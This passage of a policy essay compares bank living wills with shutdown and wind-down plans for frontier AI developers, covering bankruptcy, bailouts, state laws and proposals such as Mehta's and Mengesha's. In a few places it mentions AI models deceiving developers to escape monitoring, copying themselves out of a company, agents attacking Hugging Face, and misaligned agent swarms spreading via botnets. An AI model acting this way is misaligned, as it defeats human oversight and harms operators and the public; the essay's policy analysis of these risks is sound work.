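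Keeping the customers would be harder. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. Depositors left SVB's bridge bank even after the government had guaranteed their money, and a bankrupt developer could offer no such guarantee. Customers who stayed would have little protection if the developer rejected their contracts. Bankruptcy law lets some licensees keep using intellectual property after a rejection, but a customer who reaches a model through an API has no copy to use.

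Accounts of actual failures contain little about what happened to customers. Builder.ai entered bankruptcy in Delaware in June 2025, amid allegations that it had passed off human programmers' work as AI. Morgan Lewis says the case did little to develop the law, because it was more about alleged fraud and business failure than about AI assets. Chafetz and colleagues conclude that bankruptcy lawyers should bring in technical experts early to check whether a company's AI is real and who owns it. Neither article follows what happened to Builder.ai's customers.

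Security staff might leave even sooner than customers. Wages earned after a bankruptcy filing rank ahead of most older debts, so the company can keep paying its staff if it has cash. But AI developers pay many employees partly in shares, and shareholders are paid last. Anthropic's shares lost more than 20% of their value within a day of its stock market debut, according to Common Dreams' *‘Not One Dollar’*. In a bankruptcy, they would probably become worthless.

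Suppose 150 people guard a developer's weights, and each costs $1 million a year. Keeping them for six months would cost $75 million, a small part of the value of a frontier model. But the managers might need the judge's approval to pay retention bonuses, and creditors could object while rivals were already offering the team jobs. If the managers cut the security team before the sale to save money, the weights would have the least protection during the period when the most outsiders were inspecting them.

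### Whether the government would let a developer fail

In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested in an interview with the Wall Street Journal that the government might provide a "backstop" for the company's investments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon withdrew the idea. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a bailout and argued that other developers would take a failed company's place.

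In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, Leicht argues that OpenAI gains more from looking too big to fail than it would from a rescue. The expectation of a rescue makes it easier to raise money, as it did for large banks before 2008. He considers a bailout unlikely because OpenAI employs few people compared with the carmakers rescued in 2008–09, other companies could use its data centres and chips, and AI is unpopular with voters.

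The commitments have grown greatly since then. Anthropic withholds the total in its filing, so outside estimates differ. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) describes two. Reuters reported in September, from an earlier confidential prospectus, that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, and that about 80% of this was spending it could not cancel or would have to pay whether or not it used the capacity. MarketWatch's later figure of up to $807 billion also includes spending that Anthropic may never make. One contract, with SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

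Anthropic is not close to insolvency. It has $131 billion on hand and made $16.8 billion of revenue in the third quarter, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once delivered. If they all started at once and revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate, Anthropic would be short by about $36 billion a year before paying for anything else. Its cash would cover that gap for about three and a half years. The company can probably pay for the deals if it keeps growing, but a long fall in demand would be dangerous.

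Sacks's answer works less well if demand for AI falls everywhere, since the rivals would be in trouble too. Leicht finds it hard to see how the rest of the industry could survive if OpenAI failed. The investor Steve Eisman does not predict that OpenAI will go bankrupt, but said that if it did, the US economy would enter a recession immediately, according to Asianet Newsable's *Steve Eisman Warns OpenAI Is Now So Important*.

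The companies' finances are connected. Horowitz, in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, cites International Monetary Fund figures on 14 deals in which companies financed their own customers or suppliers. The deals involved about $300 billion of shares and $650 billion of debt, and were linked to $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. But most of this money is invested in chips and buildings, so a government worried about a recession might rescue the developer's suppliers and lenders and let the developer fail, which would leave its model weights and customers unprotected.

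A government that rules out cash payments could also rescue a developer in less obvious ways. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, call looser regulation, tax relief and protection from competition "covert" bailouts, and apply the term to a permitting bill that the Senate passed in November 2026. Their definition is so broad, however, that it could cover almost any policy that helps the industry.

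### Vanderbilt's plan for a crash

In *After the AI Crash*, written for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Ramzanali (2026) argues that Congress should prepare for a financial collapse in AI. He opposes bailing out AI companies, and says the public should get something in return for any relief, such as shares. He would restrict deals in which suppliers invest in their own customers, make companies disclose how they finance data centres, and prohibit AI developers from owning the data centres and chips they use. He would also expand unemployment insurance and create a digital regulator.

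None of his eight sets of proposals would require a developer to plan for its own failure. His proposal closest to a wind-down is for public bodies to buy data centres cheaply from bankrupt owners and turn them into a public cloud. This would preserve useful equipment, but he proposes no arrangements for the models that ran on it. Someone would have to find and erase any weights left on the servers before the sale.

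Separating developers from data centres, as he proposes, would leave a failing developer with fewer assets that other companies wanted, so its creditors would depend more on selling the model weights. But the data centres could keep running under their own management and serve whoever took over the developer's customers.

### Closing on purpose

A developer might also choose to close while it still had plenty of money. The 2026 essay *A frontier AI company should shut down* argues that one company should do so and announce that it does not know how to make powerful AI safe. This would, according to the essay, persuade governments that the danger is real and make it easier for other companies to slow down. The essay answers the objection that a closed company can do no safety research by suggesting that the company could spend all its remaining money on such research.

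Readers of the essay objected that a less careful rival could claim to have solved the safety problem and use the closure to attract investors, and that another company might hire the staff. One reader expected the US government to demand the weights, chips and research for national security reasons, while another put the chance at about even. The Commerce Department's June order showed that officials will act quickly against a model they consider dangerous, but taking over a model would be a much bigger step than restricting it.

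The essay dismisses the fear of investors' lawsuits as a poor excuse for continuing. Delaware law generally requires approval from the board and a majority of shareholder votes to dissolve a company. A company owned by Anthropic's founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. If the directors and founders agreed to close Anthropic, outside investors probably could not outvote them.

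Creditors would be a bigger obstacle. If Reuters' figures are right, Anthropic has to pay about $414 billion for computing capacity even if it never uses any, and it has $131 billion. It could close and pay everyone in full only if suppliers recovered about two-thirds of the $414 billion by renting the capacity to others. Otherwise, a closure on safety grounds would end in bankruptcy, and the directors' duty to creditors would favour selling the model the founders wanted to retire. Directors who deleted the weights first could face claims for destroying the company's most valuable asset.

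One reader suggested that a company could stop training new models and keep serving the old ones. This would be much easier to afford, at least until customers left for better models. Even so, Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as ruling out slowing down unilaterally.

### What a wind-down plan would have to settle

- How much cash the developer needs for an orderly closure, and when the board must decide, so that it does not wait until only a sale of the weights can pay its debts.
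- Which computing contracts keep customers' services running, how long the developer will keep paying for them, and which licensors have agreed in advance to let their licences continue.
- Who may buy the weights, what security they must have and how many copies the developer may sell, since the highest total bid may come from the most buyers.
- Whether lenders may take the weights as security for a loan, and who would hold them if the developer defaulted.
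- Where every copy is, including those on rented servers, and who will confirm its deletion before anyone sells the equipment.
- Who will employ the security staff after a filing, and what money, protected from other creditors, will pay them to stay.
- How customers will get their data back and how much notice they will receive, because a rejected contract leaves them with little more than a claim for damages.
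- Who may order the destruction of weights that are too dangerous to sell or that nobody will buy, and how creditors will be compensated.
- What the developer will do if the government demands the weights, and which court or official can settle the dispute.

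## Laws and proposals for AI shutdown plans

In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required AI developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models and to describe in advance when they would do so. Since then, California and New York have adopted laws that require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and respond to serious incidents. Neither law requires a plan for pausing training, withdrawing a model or closing the company. There are few proposals for an AI version of the bank living will, and the most direct one is a single row in a table.

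### California's vetoed bill

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required a developer to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before it started training a covered model. The bill mainly covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost over $100 million. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy of the model that the developer controlled, including modified copies. A developer that had released its model's weights would not have had to stop copies on other people's computers.

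The bill would have required developers to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. It defined critical infrastructure as systems whose loss would seriously harm the state's security, economy, public health or safety. This is close to the concept of a bank's critical functions, but the bill would not have required developers to find out beforehand which hospitals or power companies used a model.

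The bill also required a written safety protocol that described in detail the conditions for a full shutdown. The developer had to state the protocol's requirements objectively enough for an outsider to tell whether it had followed them. Many of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues later graded would probably have failed this test, because they said only that the company "may consider" pausing. An independent auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and the state's attorney general could have read the unredacted protocol and sued the developer.

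These duties were strong, but they covered only a complete stop. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic halted only some of their training and testing. A developer with a reliable off switch could have met the bill's requirements without a plan for a partial halt, for warning customers or for restarting.

### What California and New York require now

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its main duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that covers ten subjects, according to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The subject closest to a shutdown plan is how the developer identifies and responds to "critical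 safety incidents". A developer could cover this subject with anything from a paragraph about its incident team to a tested procedure for withdrawing a model.

SB 53 makes a developer's own promises enforceable. If a company writes a pause trigger into its framework and then ignores it, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the company can remove the trigger, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The law may also discourage strong promises, such as the commitment to stop development that OpenAI left out of its Frontier Governance Framework.

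The penalty is also small for the largest developers. At the rate of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, $1 million is about eight minutes' worth.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count before anyone is hurt, but only if the deception clearly and materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Because the definition is so narrow, a plan that started only with such an incident would often start too late.

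New York's RAISE Act is similar. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists the same ten subjects but requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle them. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, to carry out the law. The office and the attorney general will share enforcement, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*.

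New York's officials will therefore work alongside bank examiners, but the law does not require shutdown plans for them to examine. Legislators also dropped a requirement for outside audits and lowered the fines before the law was final, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The think tank CSIS found a similar pattern when it compared state bills up to June 2026. The strictest bills had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law (CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*).

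### European and Chinese emergency rules

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) summarises its safety rules. Under the code, developers define tiers of risk by what their models can do, including at least one that no current model has reached. They also estimate when their models might pass the highest tier, so that authorities can prepare. They have two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The AI Act itself gives the European Commission the power to order a withdrawal or recall.

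China's rules deal more directly with what happens during an emergency. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines on emergencies at generative AI services, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. The guidelines cover prevention, monitoring, response and recovery, and recommend that companies assess their response afterwards. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that China's AI rules mainly address harmful content and security, not catastrophes.

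The researchers want China to require safety frameworks like those of Western developers, and they place these frameworks in the prevention and monitoring phases. They compare their focus to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. A living will is more like a fire escape, because a company needs it when prevention has failed.

### Mehta's living wills and safety buffers

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, matches six tools of bank regulation with AI equivalents. He pairs living wills with "AI retirement and emergency shutdown plans", in which developers would commit in advance to safe ways of interrupting or retiring dangerous models. Developers would also discover hidden dependencies before a crisis. Mehta adds that Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its safety policy, which removed earlier commitments to pause, makes a formal equivalent of the living will more necessary.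 He does not specify what the plan would contain, who would review it or what would happen if it were poor.

Most of the paper describes a broader warning system for AI models that developers use internally. A government coordinator would receive reports of dangerous capabilities and security breaches, then pass them to specialist groups. Each group would keep a prepared playbook with steps such as isolating a network or revoking access to a model. These playbooks are closer to a working emergency plan than anything in the living-will row, although their writers would include outside experts and officials as well as developers' staff.

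Mehta also proposes "safety buffers", precautions that become stricter as a model becomes riskier, much as a bank needs more capital for riskier assets. The main measure, effective compute-at-risk, is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by scores for the model's autonomy and reach. Each score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry.

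Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁷ operations and rates its autonomy at 0.8. While only a few staff use the model, its reach is 0.05 and its score is 4 × 10²⁵. If the developer connects it to many more systems and its reach rises to 0.6, the score rises twelvefold to 4.8 × 10²⁶. The developer would then have to add precautions such as more audits, tighter limits on the model's tools, or a slower release.

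A second measure counts the hours that experts have spent attacking the model, adjusted for the experts' independence and access. In Mehta's provisional figures, an hour with full access to the model's internals counts five times as much as an hour with ordinary access. A third measure scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Models that do badly on these measures would need larger buffers.

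A supervisor could not use any of these measures to estimate how much harm a withdrawal would do. Effective compute-at-risk estimates the damage a misaligned model could cause while running, whereas bank planners also consider what happens when a service stops. A model that drafts notes in thousands of hospitals would score high on reach, so its developer would need more safeguards, but the score would not lead the developer to arrange replacements. A shutdown plan would need a separate estimate of who relies on the model and how many days each group would take to switch.

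Mehta's designation of "Systemically Important AI Institutions" may be more useful here. It would apply stricter rules to developers whose failure or compromise would have serious effects across the AI industry, and a law could require the same developers to write shutdown plans. For now, he proposes only a voluntary pilot, partly because the US agencies he has in mind lack the power to demand incident reports.

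### Mengesha's registry of response plans

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) gives more detail on how companies might file emergency plans. It assumes that prevention will sometimes fail and argues that existing safety frameworks leave companies to improvise a joint response when it does. Under its proposal, a public authority would publish a set of scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of the company but cannot improve itself further. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make it act, what it would do, and what resources it had set aside.

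The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. For instance, a developer might expect its cloud provider to disconnect a stolen copy of a model, while the provider expects the developer to identify the copy first. A supervisor who read only the developer's plan would miss this problem. Drills and real incidents would lead to new scenarios.

Mengesha argues that companies have little reason to prepare shutdown plans voluntarily, because they pay for the preparation while everyone shares the benefit. Vague plans also leave them more room to bargain with regulators and competitors. He suggests rewarding good plans with access to public computing resources or government contracts. Companies could also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act when their own triggers were met.

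The bond would have to be large enough to matter. A developer that had posted $200 million would save money by forfeiting it if withdrawing the model would cost $1 billion in sales. Mengesha thinks that disclosure without legal commitments might still improve coordination considerably. That is plausible for mismatched plans, which the companies would want to fix. Disclosure may do less about weaknesses that are expensive to fix, since banks often left these in place until a supervisor found them.

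### Three blueprints for a federal law

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a US law based on SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which OpenAI considers an emerging consensus. The law's minimum requirements include risk evaluations, annual audits and incident reports, but not a shutdown plan. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests models, would evaluate the most capable ones before public release. It could recommend safeguards but not block the release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

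Khan (2026) critiques the blueprint in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology. She points out that the evaluation would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's staffing. OpenAI also wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress did this before CAISI had working methods, developers could lose their state duties before the federal ones had any practical effect.

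Anthropic (2026) published its own framework eight days after OpenAI's. One of its options for legislators would let an agency ban a developer from releasing further models and, in extreme cases, make it restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, the law might require the agency to go to court and base its case on specific violations, such as a missing evaluation. Two days after Anthropic published the framework, the Commerce Department issued its order on Claude Fable 5 without any of these protections.

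Anthropic's framework would let an agency order a restriction, but it does not require a developer's safety framework to include a method for carrying one out. Anthropic itself had no such method when the Fable 5 order arrived.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) makes the most far-reaching proposal. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would require every developer's safety framework to include the conditions for stopping development or deployment. If a developer and its regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would halt until they had settled the dispute. Examiners modelled on the Federal Reserve's permanent teams at the largest banks would check whether each developer followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough.

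ARI would also let senior federal officials halt development, internal use or release in an emergency, or recall a model. Such an order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Pause triggers would then have both a reviewer and a sanction, which no developer's current framework provides. But ARI concentrates on when to stop and omits most of what happens next, including replacement services for customers, the test for restarting and funding for a wind-down.

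In July 2026, members of both chambers of Congress introduced legislation that would require developers to be able to shut down the most powerful AI systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). California's vetoed bill contained a similar requirement.

### The texts compared

| Text | Plan or framework required | What it covers on stopping or emergencies | Reviewer | If it is inadequate |
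|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Safety protocol and shutdown capability | Conditions for a full shutdown; disruption of critical infrastructure | Independent auditor; attorney general has access | Attorney general can sue |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Published safety framework | Response to critical safety incidents | No official has to approve it | Up to $1 million per violation |
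| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Published safety framework | Response to critical safety incidents, in detail | Office in the financial regulator | Civil fines |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Safety framework | Risk tiers, evaluation triggers, incident deadlines | European Commission, under the AI Act | Fines or restrictions under the Act |
| OpenAI blueprint | Published safety framework | Incident reports | Annual auditor; CAISI evaluates models | Penalties left to legislators; CAISI cannot block a release |
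| Anthropic framework | Published safety framework | Incident reports | Independent evaluator and an agency | Fines; possible bans or restrictions |
| ARI blueprint | Framework that meets federal standards | Conditions for stopping; emergency halt and recall | Government examiners | Penalties; halt during a dispute |
| Mehta | Retirement and emergency shutdown plan | Safe interruption or retirement; hidden dependencies | Not specified | Not specified |
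| Mengesha | Response plan for each scenario | Triggers, actions and resources | Public registry authority | Lost benefits or a forfeited bond |

### What a full requirement would add to SB 53

SB 53 is a useful starting point because it already applies to the largest developers and makes them follow what they publish. To turn its incident-response duty into a shutdown plan, legislators would first have to widen the events it covers. The plan should apply when model weights are stolen, even if no one has been hurt, when a government orders a shutdown, when a developer retires a model for commercial reasons, and when a developer runs short of cash. These events require different responses, since a developer can give customers months of notice before retiring a model but may have to halt a stolen one within hours.

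The developer would then have to describe several degrees of stopping, from pausing one kind of training to withdrawing every model. For each, it would name the person who decides and a deputy, the services that must continue, and the computing capacity and staff those services need. It would also state what test result would allow work to restart. The plan for closing the company would have to cover the sale and deletion of model weights, which SB 53 does not mention.

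Someone would have to test these plans. For example, an evaluator could give a developer four hours to withdraw a test model from everyone except ten simulated hospitals. The evaluator would record how many copies were still running after four hours, whether any hospital lost service, and how long staff needed to restore access for everyone else. The supervisor would learn more from a failed drill, such as one in which the developer cut off all ten hospitals, than from another draft of the plan.

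The state would also need an official who could reject the plan. The two US grades for living wills, "deficiency" and "shortcoming", would work well for this. A developer that could not find all running copies of its model would have a deficiency, while one with an outdated contact list would have a shortcoming. A deficiency could bar the developer from starting a larger training run until it passed a second drill, which would matter more to it than a $1 million fine. Anthropic suggests fines that rise with repeated violations and with a company's global revenue.

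Bankruptcy law is federal, so Congress, not California, would have to decide whether safety rules may limit a sale of model weights that creditors want. California could probably still require a solvent developer to set aside money for security staff.

### Cost and secrecy

A frontier developer could easily afford these plans, though companies will object to the expense. The OCC estimated that its recovery-planning guidelines, since abolished, cost each bank about $1 million a year. Realistic drills would cost more. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, taking all its models offline for an hour would interrupt about $7.6 million of revenue. An hour-long drill on 1% of its traffic would interrupt about $76,000 and could still show whether staff can separate one group of customers from another.

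Mengesha identifies two problems that are harder to reduce. False alarms make people take triggers less seriously and create pressure to relax them, and monitoring declines into occasional check-ins unless the indicators get constant attention. A short plan that the developer tests often would therefore be better than the long narratives that Gould and Hill criticise at banks.

Secrecy is a more serious problem, because a list of where every copy of a model is stored would help a thief. The usual answer is to publish part of the plan and give the rest to the supervisor, as banks do. SB 53 already lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish. Khan criticizes OpenAI's similar proposal because the developer would decide what to withhold and the auditor would not check whether the public report was complete. She recommends filing an unredacted copy with a regulator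 and having someone settle disputes over redactions. The regulator would then be a target for thieves too, so it might be safer for its staff to inspect the most sensitive lists at the developer's offices.

### Large developers' advantage

A fixed cost is a heavier burden for a small company. If a plan cost $5 million a year, that would be about 1% of revenue for a developer just above California's $500 million threshold, but less than 0.01% for Anthropic. Khan compares audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to join the frontier. Mehta proposes reducing the burden with requirements that grow with a developer's capabilities, free compliance tools, and grants for academic and non-profit developers.

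Exempting small companies entirely is risky, as Silicon Valley Bank's rapid growth showed. An AI company could train a dangerous model before it earned much revenue. It should at least have to show that it can stop the model and find every copy, which costs far less when the company has few customers. The longer parts of the plan could wait until more people depended on the company.

### Abuse by the state

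A government could use a shutdown plan against a company it disliked. Officials would learn from the plan which services to cut off and whom to call, and the developer would already have built the means to cut them off. Mehta counts this danger among the main limits of his own proposal. He warns that officials could use safety reports for surveillance, demand secret access to models or retaliate against developers that fell out of favour. A hostile government could also inherit a system that companies had joined voluntarily under a friendlier government. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude shows that conflict between a developer and the government is realistic.

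Mehta's remedies include legal limits on how officials may use the reports, an oversight board with seats for developers and civil society, and laws that expire unless the legislature renews them. ARI's blueprint would expire after nine years. These measures would help only if courts and legislators were willing to restrain those officials.

The Fable 5 order is a reason to write the rules anyway, because the government withdrew a model when no shutdown law existed. Under ARI's rules, the order of Friday 12 June would have lapsed on Monday evening unless the government had asked a court to extend it, and the court would have required substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The controls instead lasted 18 days, and no court ruled on them.

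## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Banks and AI developers both tend to be too optimistic when they plan for their own emergencies. Silicon Valley Bank called its failure unlikely three months before it failed. Credit Suisse counted on selling businesses at prices nobody would pay, and Citigroup's estimates of its subsidiaries' needs were materially wrong. In June 2026 OpenAI's responders advised that a suspicious evaluation did not need to stop, and two weeks later the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. If Reuters' figures are right, Anthropic has promised its computing suppliers about three times the cash it has, which makes sense only if it keeps growing.

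The emergency also tends to differ from the one in the plan. Credit Suisse had prepared for capital losses, but then its clients withdrew their money. Most thresholds in developers' safety frameworks concern a model's capabilities, but most of the 2026 pauses followed actions by agents. Anthropic had no way to cut off only some users when the order on Fable 5 arrived. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 but had not prepared for nearly all the staff threatening to leave. Legislators can plan just as narrowly. Under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only once it leads to death or injury.

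Preparation often helped even when nobody followed the plan. UBS could examine Credit Suisse quickly because FINMA had insisted on a data room. OpenAI could bring back GPT-4o within days because it was still running the model for other customers. Most of the preparations that helped were general, such as good records, spare copies and practised staff. Companies tended to put these in place after an outsider found them missing, as HSBC and Lloyds did in Britain.

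### No balance sheet for danger

Law and accounting define when a bank has failed. A bank is insolvent if its debts exceed its assets, and it has also failed if it cannot pay its depositors today, whatever its accounts show. No law defines when a model is too dangerous to run, which Mehta lists among the limits of his own proposal. Because capability is not recorded on a balance sheet, an auditor has no accounting identity to check. A bank's loan to a company should match a debt in the company's records, but a model's skill at breaking into computers has no matching entry in anyone else's accounts.

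Mehta adds that a bank's trading partners constantly reprice its risk, while no market does this for an AI developer. Anthropic's shares now have a price, but that price mainly reflects expected profits, and a dangerous model can be profitable until it does harm.

Bank figures are less reliable than this contrast suggests. Credit Suisse met its capital requirements throughout the run that ended it. Regulators have also learned to distrust banks' own models. Mehta notes that under the latest international rules, a bank that calculates its risk-weighted assets with its own model must report at least 72.5% of what a standard method gives. If the standard method gives $400 billion and the bank's model gives $240 billion, the bank has to use $290 billion. Mehta wants similar standard tables for scoring an AI model's autonomy and reach, so that a developer cannot lower its score by choosing convenient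 assumptions.

A developer can also tie a trigger to an event, such as an agent reaching the internet from a sealed environment. People can establish whether that happened even if they can't agree on how dangerous the agent is. A rough measure of capabilities is good enough if crossing the threshold only requires the board to make a decision.

Mehta considers a harsher criticism, that ratios and buffers could make estimates built on other estimates look rigorous and so falsely reassure people. He replies that he is borrowing the function of bank rules, not their form, and that pilot exercises could prove his measures wrong. This is a good reason to run a pilot, but it would do little to justify a law that adopted the ratios before anyone had run the exercises.

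### Reviews that arrive too late

The eight largest US banks waited almost 11 months for feedback on their 2025 plans. If an AI developer waited that long for feedback on a plan for one model, it might already have replaced the model. Mehta points out that AI capabilities advance in cycles of weeks to quarters, while credit cycles take years. OpenAI suspected that Astra had reached its Critical level, and 25 days later decided that the safeguards were good enough for release.

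Much of a shutdown plan stays the same from one model to the next, including who can order a halt, how staff find every copy of the model and which customers need a substitute. A supervisor could test those parts on a fixed schedule.

For the parts that do change, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Developers would also state in advance which checks they must finish before their next major step. If each generation takes five months to build and eight to check, and one team does all the checking, the backlog grows with every generation. The researchers call this "review debt". They accept that developers would try to game both figures and that neither shows whether a model is safe.

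### When the service is the danger

Resolution protects the public by keeping a bank's critical functions running, whereas an AI emergency may require stopping a model's. If officials doubt a bank's soundness on a Friday evening, they try to ensure that its customers can still make payments on Monday. If they suspect that a model is helping attackers, keeping it available until Monday could increase the harm.

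This conflict is limited because a hospital doesn't need one particular model to get its notes. Planners can protect the hospital by having a replacement ready, and the FSB's test for critical functions already covers whether others could provide a service. A map of critical functions is therefore still useful to an AI supervisor, but its main purpose becomes helping customers cope without the supplier.

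Stopping models that only the developer's own staff use raises less of a conflict, since it cuts off no outside customers. Mehta would begin with these models, partly because the most capable versions usually appear inside the company first, where few rules cover them.

The conflict is hardest to avoid when a widely used model shares a dangerous flaw with its rivals. Customers then have no safe AI substitute, and someone has to weigh the harm of stopping against the harm of continuing. Bank resolution rules offer little guidance, because they treat interruption as the main danger.

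### Losses that creditors cannot absorb

A bail-in moves a bank's losses to its shareholders and bondholders. Nothing similar works for stolen weights, because imposing losses on a developer's creditors does not delete the stolen copy.

Legal liability is a partial substitute. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues that developers already have good reason to be careful because they are liable for harm their systems cause (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, makes a similar point in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (The Straits Times).

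Liability gives a company no extra reason to be careful about damage beyond what it can pay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is not a careful estimate, but if the damage came to $300 billion, Anthropic's $131 billion on hand would cover less than half.

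Money set aside in advance can cover the financial costs of a wind-down, such as security staff's wages and some of what customers spend on switching. If a harm cannot be undone, the developer has to spend the money on preventing it and has to stop earlier than a bank would.

### The missing institutions

Governments can deal with a failing bank through a resolution authority, a deposit insurance fund and a central bank that lends in emergencies. AI has no equivalents. Mehta considers the lack of a lender of last resort especially serious. A central bank can flood the financial system with cash if other defences fail, but nobody has a comparable remedy once a misaligned AI system has spread.

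Emergency lending would help only if an AI developer ran out of money. The developer could use a loan to pay its security staff and serve customers while it looked for a buyer, but no loan would make a dangerous model safe. To deal with a dangerous model, officials need the power to take it out of use quickly. In June 2026 Amodei proposed that a government agency be able to block or withdraw models that pose an unacceptable risk, with the US aviation regulator as the example, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*. An aviation regulator can ground an aircraft without taking over the airline, and a government could likewise start with the power to withdraw models before it had a full resolution authority.

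Banking did not always have these institutions either. The FDIC could not take over Lehman Brothers in 2008, and Switzerland created its public liquidity backstop only in the week it needed one. Supervision can begin without a law. Before the US had a central bank, New York's clearing house inspected members rumoured to be in trouble, published the results, and suspended or expelled those that failed the inspection. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite this as a precedent for the contract they propose.

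Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is sceptical of such voluntary arrangements. He objects to Amodei's comparison of outside evaluators with bank supervisors, arguing that supervisors are effective only when backed by serious government penalties. The clearing house is a partial counterexample, because it disciplined banks without government backing. It could do so because its members needed it to settle payments with one another, so expulsion harmed them. METR has nothing comparable to withhold from Anthropic. A private AI supervisor would need similar leverage over developers, perhaps through the cloud companies that rent them chips.

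### The cost of pausing alone

Writing a resolution plan puts a bank at little competitive disadvantage, because its large rivals must write one too and the bank keeps operating while it does so. A developer that pauses alone, however, may fall behind its rivals.

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement about this problem. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). They wrote that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI's acceleration, as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical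 and governance tools for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. The invented scores below show how the dilemma works for two developers, where higher is better.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 3, B gets 10 |
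| A continues | A gets 10, B gets 3 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

Whatever B does, A gets 2 more points by continuing than by pausing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore continue and get 5 each, although they would get 8 each if both paused. A penalty of more than 2 points for continuing would make pausing the better choice for each, whatever the other did.

In September, Amodei proposed three steps towards a slower pace. Outside evaluators working inside each company would check whether it kept its commitments. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law prevents such agreements. Democratic governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei wants developers to take enough time to make their models safe, but he does not want to halt training. He thinks an extra year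 or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. The 2026 pauses lasted only weeks, so they are poor evidence of what a slowdown of that length would cost.

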